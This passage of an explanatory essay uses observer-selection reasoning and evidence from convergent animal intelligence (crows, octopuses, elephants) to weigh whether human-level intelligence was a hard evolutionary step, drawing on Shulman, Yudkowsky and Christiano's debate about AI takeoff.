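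Suppose that each lineage of clever animals has a 1 in 100 chance of leaping ahead if J is true and a 1 in 1,000 chance if J is false. If we had picked our lineage at random and found that it had leapt, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and the probability of J would rise from 30% to 81%. But we didn't pick it at random, so we should use the chance that at least one lineage leaps. If Earth has had 1,000 such lineages, that chance is almost 100% if J is true and 63% if J is false. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, and the probability of J rises from 30% to 40%.

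If there are enough other planets, there will be observers whose species made the leap whether or not J is true. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of whatever group of observers exists, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. The self-indication assumption instead favours hypotheses that predict more observers. If each planet can have at most one civilization, J predicts about 1.6 times as many planets with observers, so the ratio stays near 1.6. Philosophers haven't settled which assumption is right.

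Observer selection is another reason for p to be high, so if our value of p already allows for it, we shouldn't apply it again as a separate discount. It also affects some parts of the human case more than others. Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they need not have evolved quickly or ended up so far ahead of every other living species, so those details can still be evidence.

Biologists have long disagreed about how much luck was involved in the evolution of human intelligence. Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were replayed, nothing like human intelligence would probably appear. Simon Conway Morris argued that it probably would, because unrelated lineages so often arrive at similar solutions, a pattern known as convergence. For example, octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent, even though the last common ancestor of all three resembled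 a flatworm.

In a set of slides on observer selection, Shulman infers that the intelligence of animals like chimpanzees, crows and octopuses is relatively easy to evolve from their common ancestor, and describes three possibilities. Human-level intelligence might also be fairly easy to evolve. There might be a hard step between these animals and humans. Or the common ancestor might have had an unusually extensible nervous system, in which case the luck came before the lineages separated.

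If the step from apes to humans was hard, our existence is little evidence of how soon engineers will manage it. They might spend a long time with systems at the level of a clever animal and then see a real jump. If the luck came earlier, in an ancestor we share with octopuses and crows, those animals aren't independent evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because they inherited the same good start. If human-level intelligence is easy to evolve, something other than luck has to explain why only one lineage has evolved it. One explanation would be that other animals gained little from being more intelligent, which would support Christiano.

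In Shulman and Yudkowsky's log, Shulman points out that birds, like primates, have unusually many neurons for the size of their brains. The two groups evolved this advantage separately, so it probably wasn't the rare ingredient in the human leap. Crows and parrots have had it for millions of years without producing a civilization. Shulman also suggests that the return to intelligence could be four to ten times lower for elephants or orcas than for humans. This evidence makes Christiano's explanation more plausible, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who would say that crows never had enough general intelligence for it to start producing returns.
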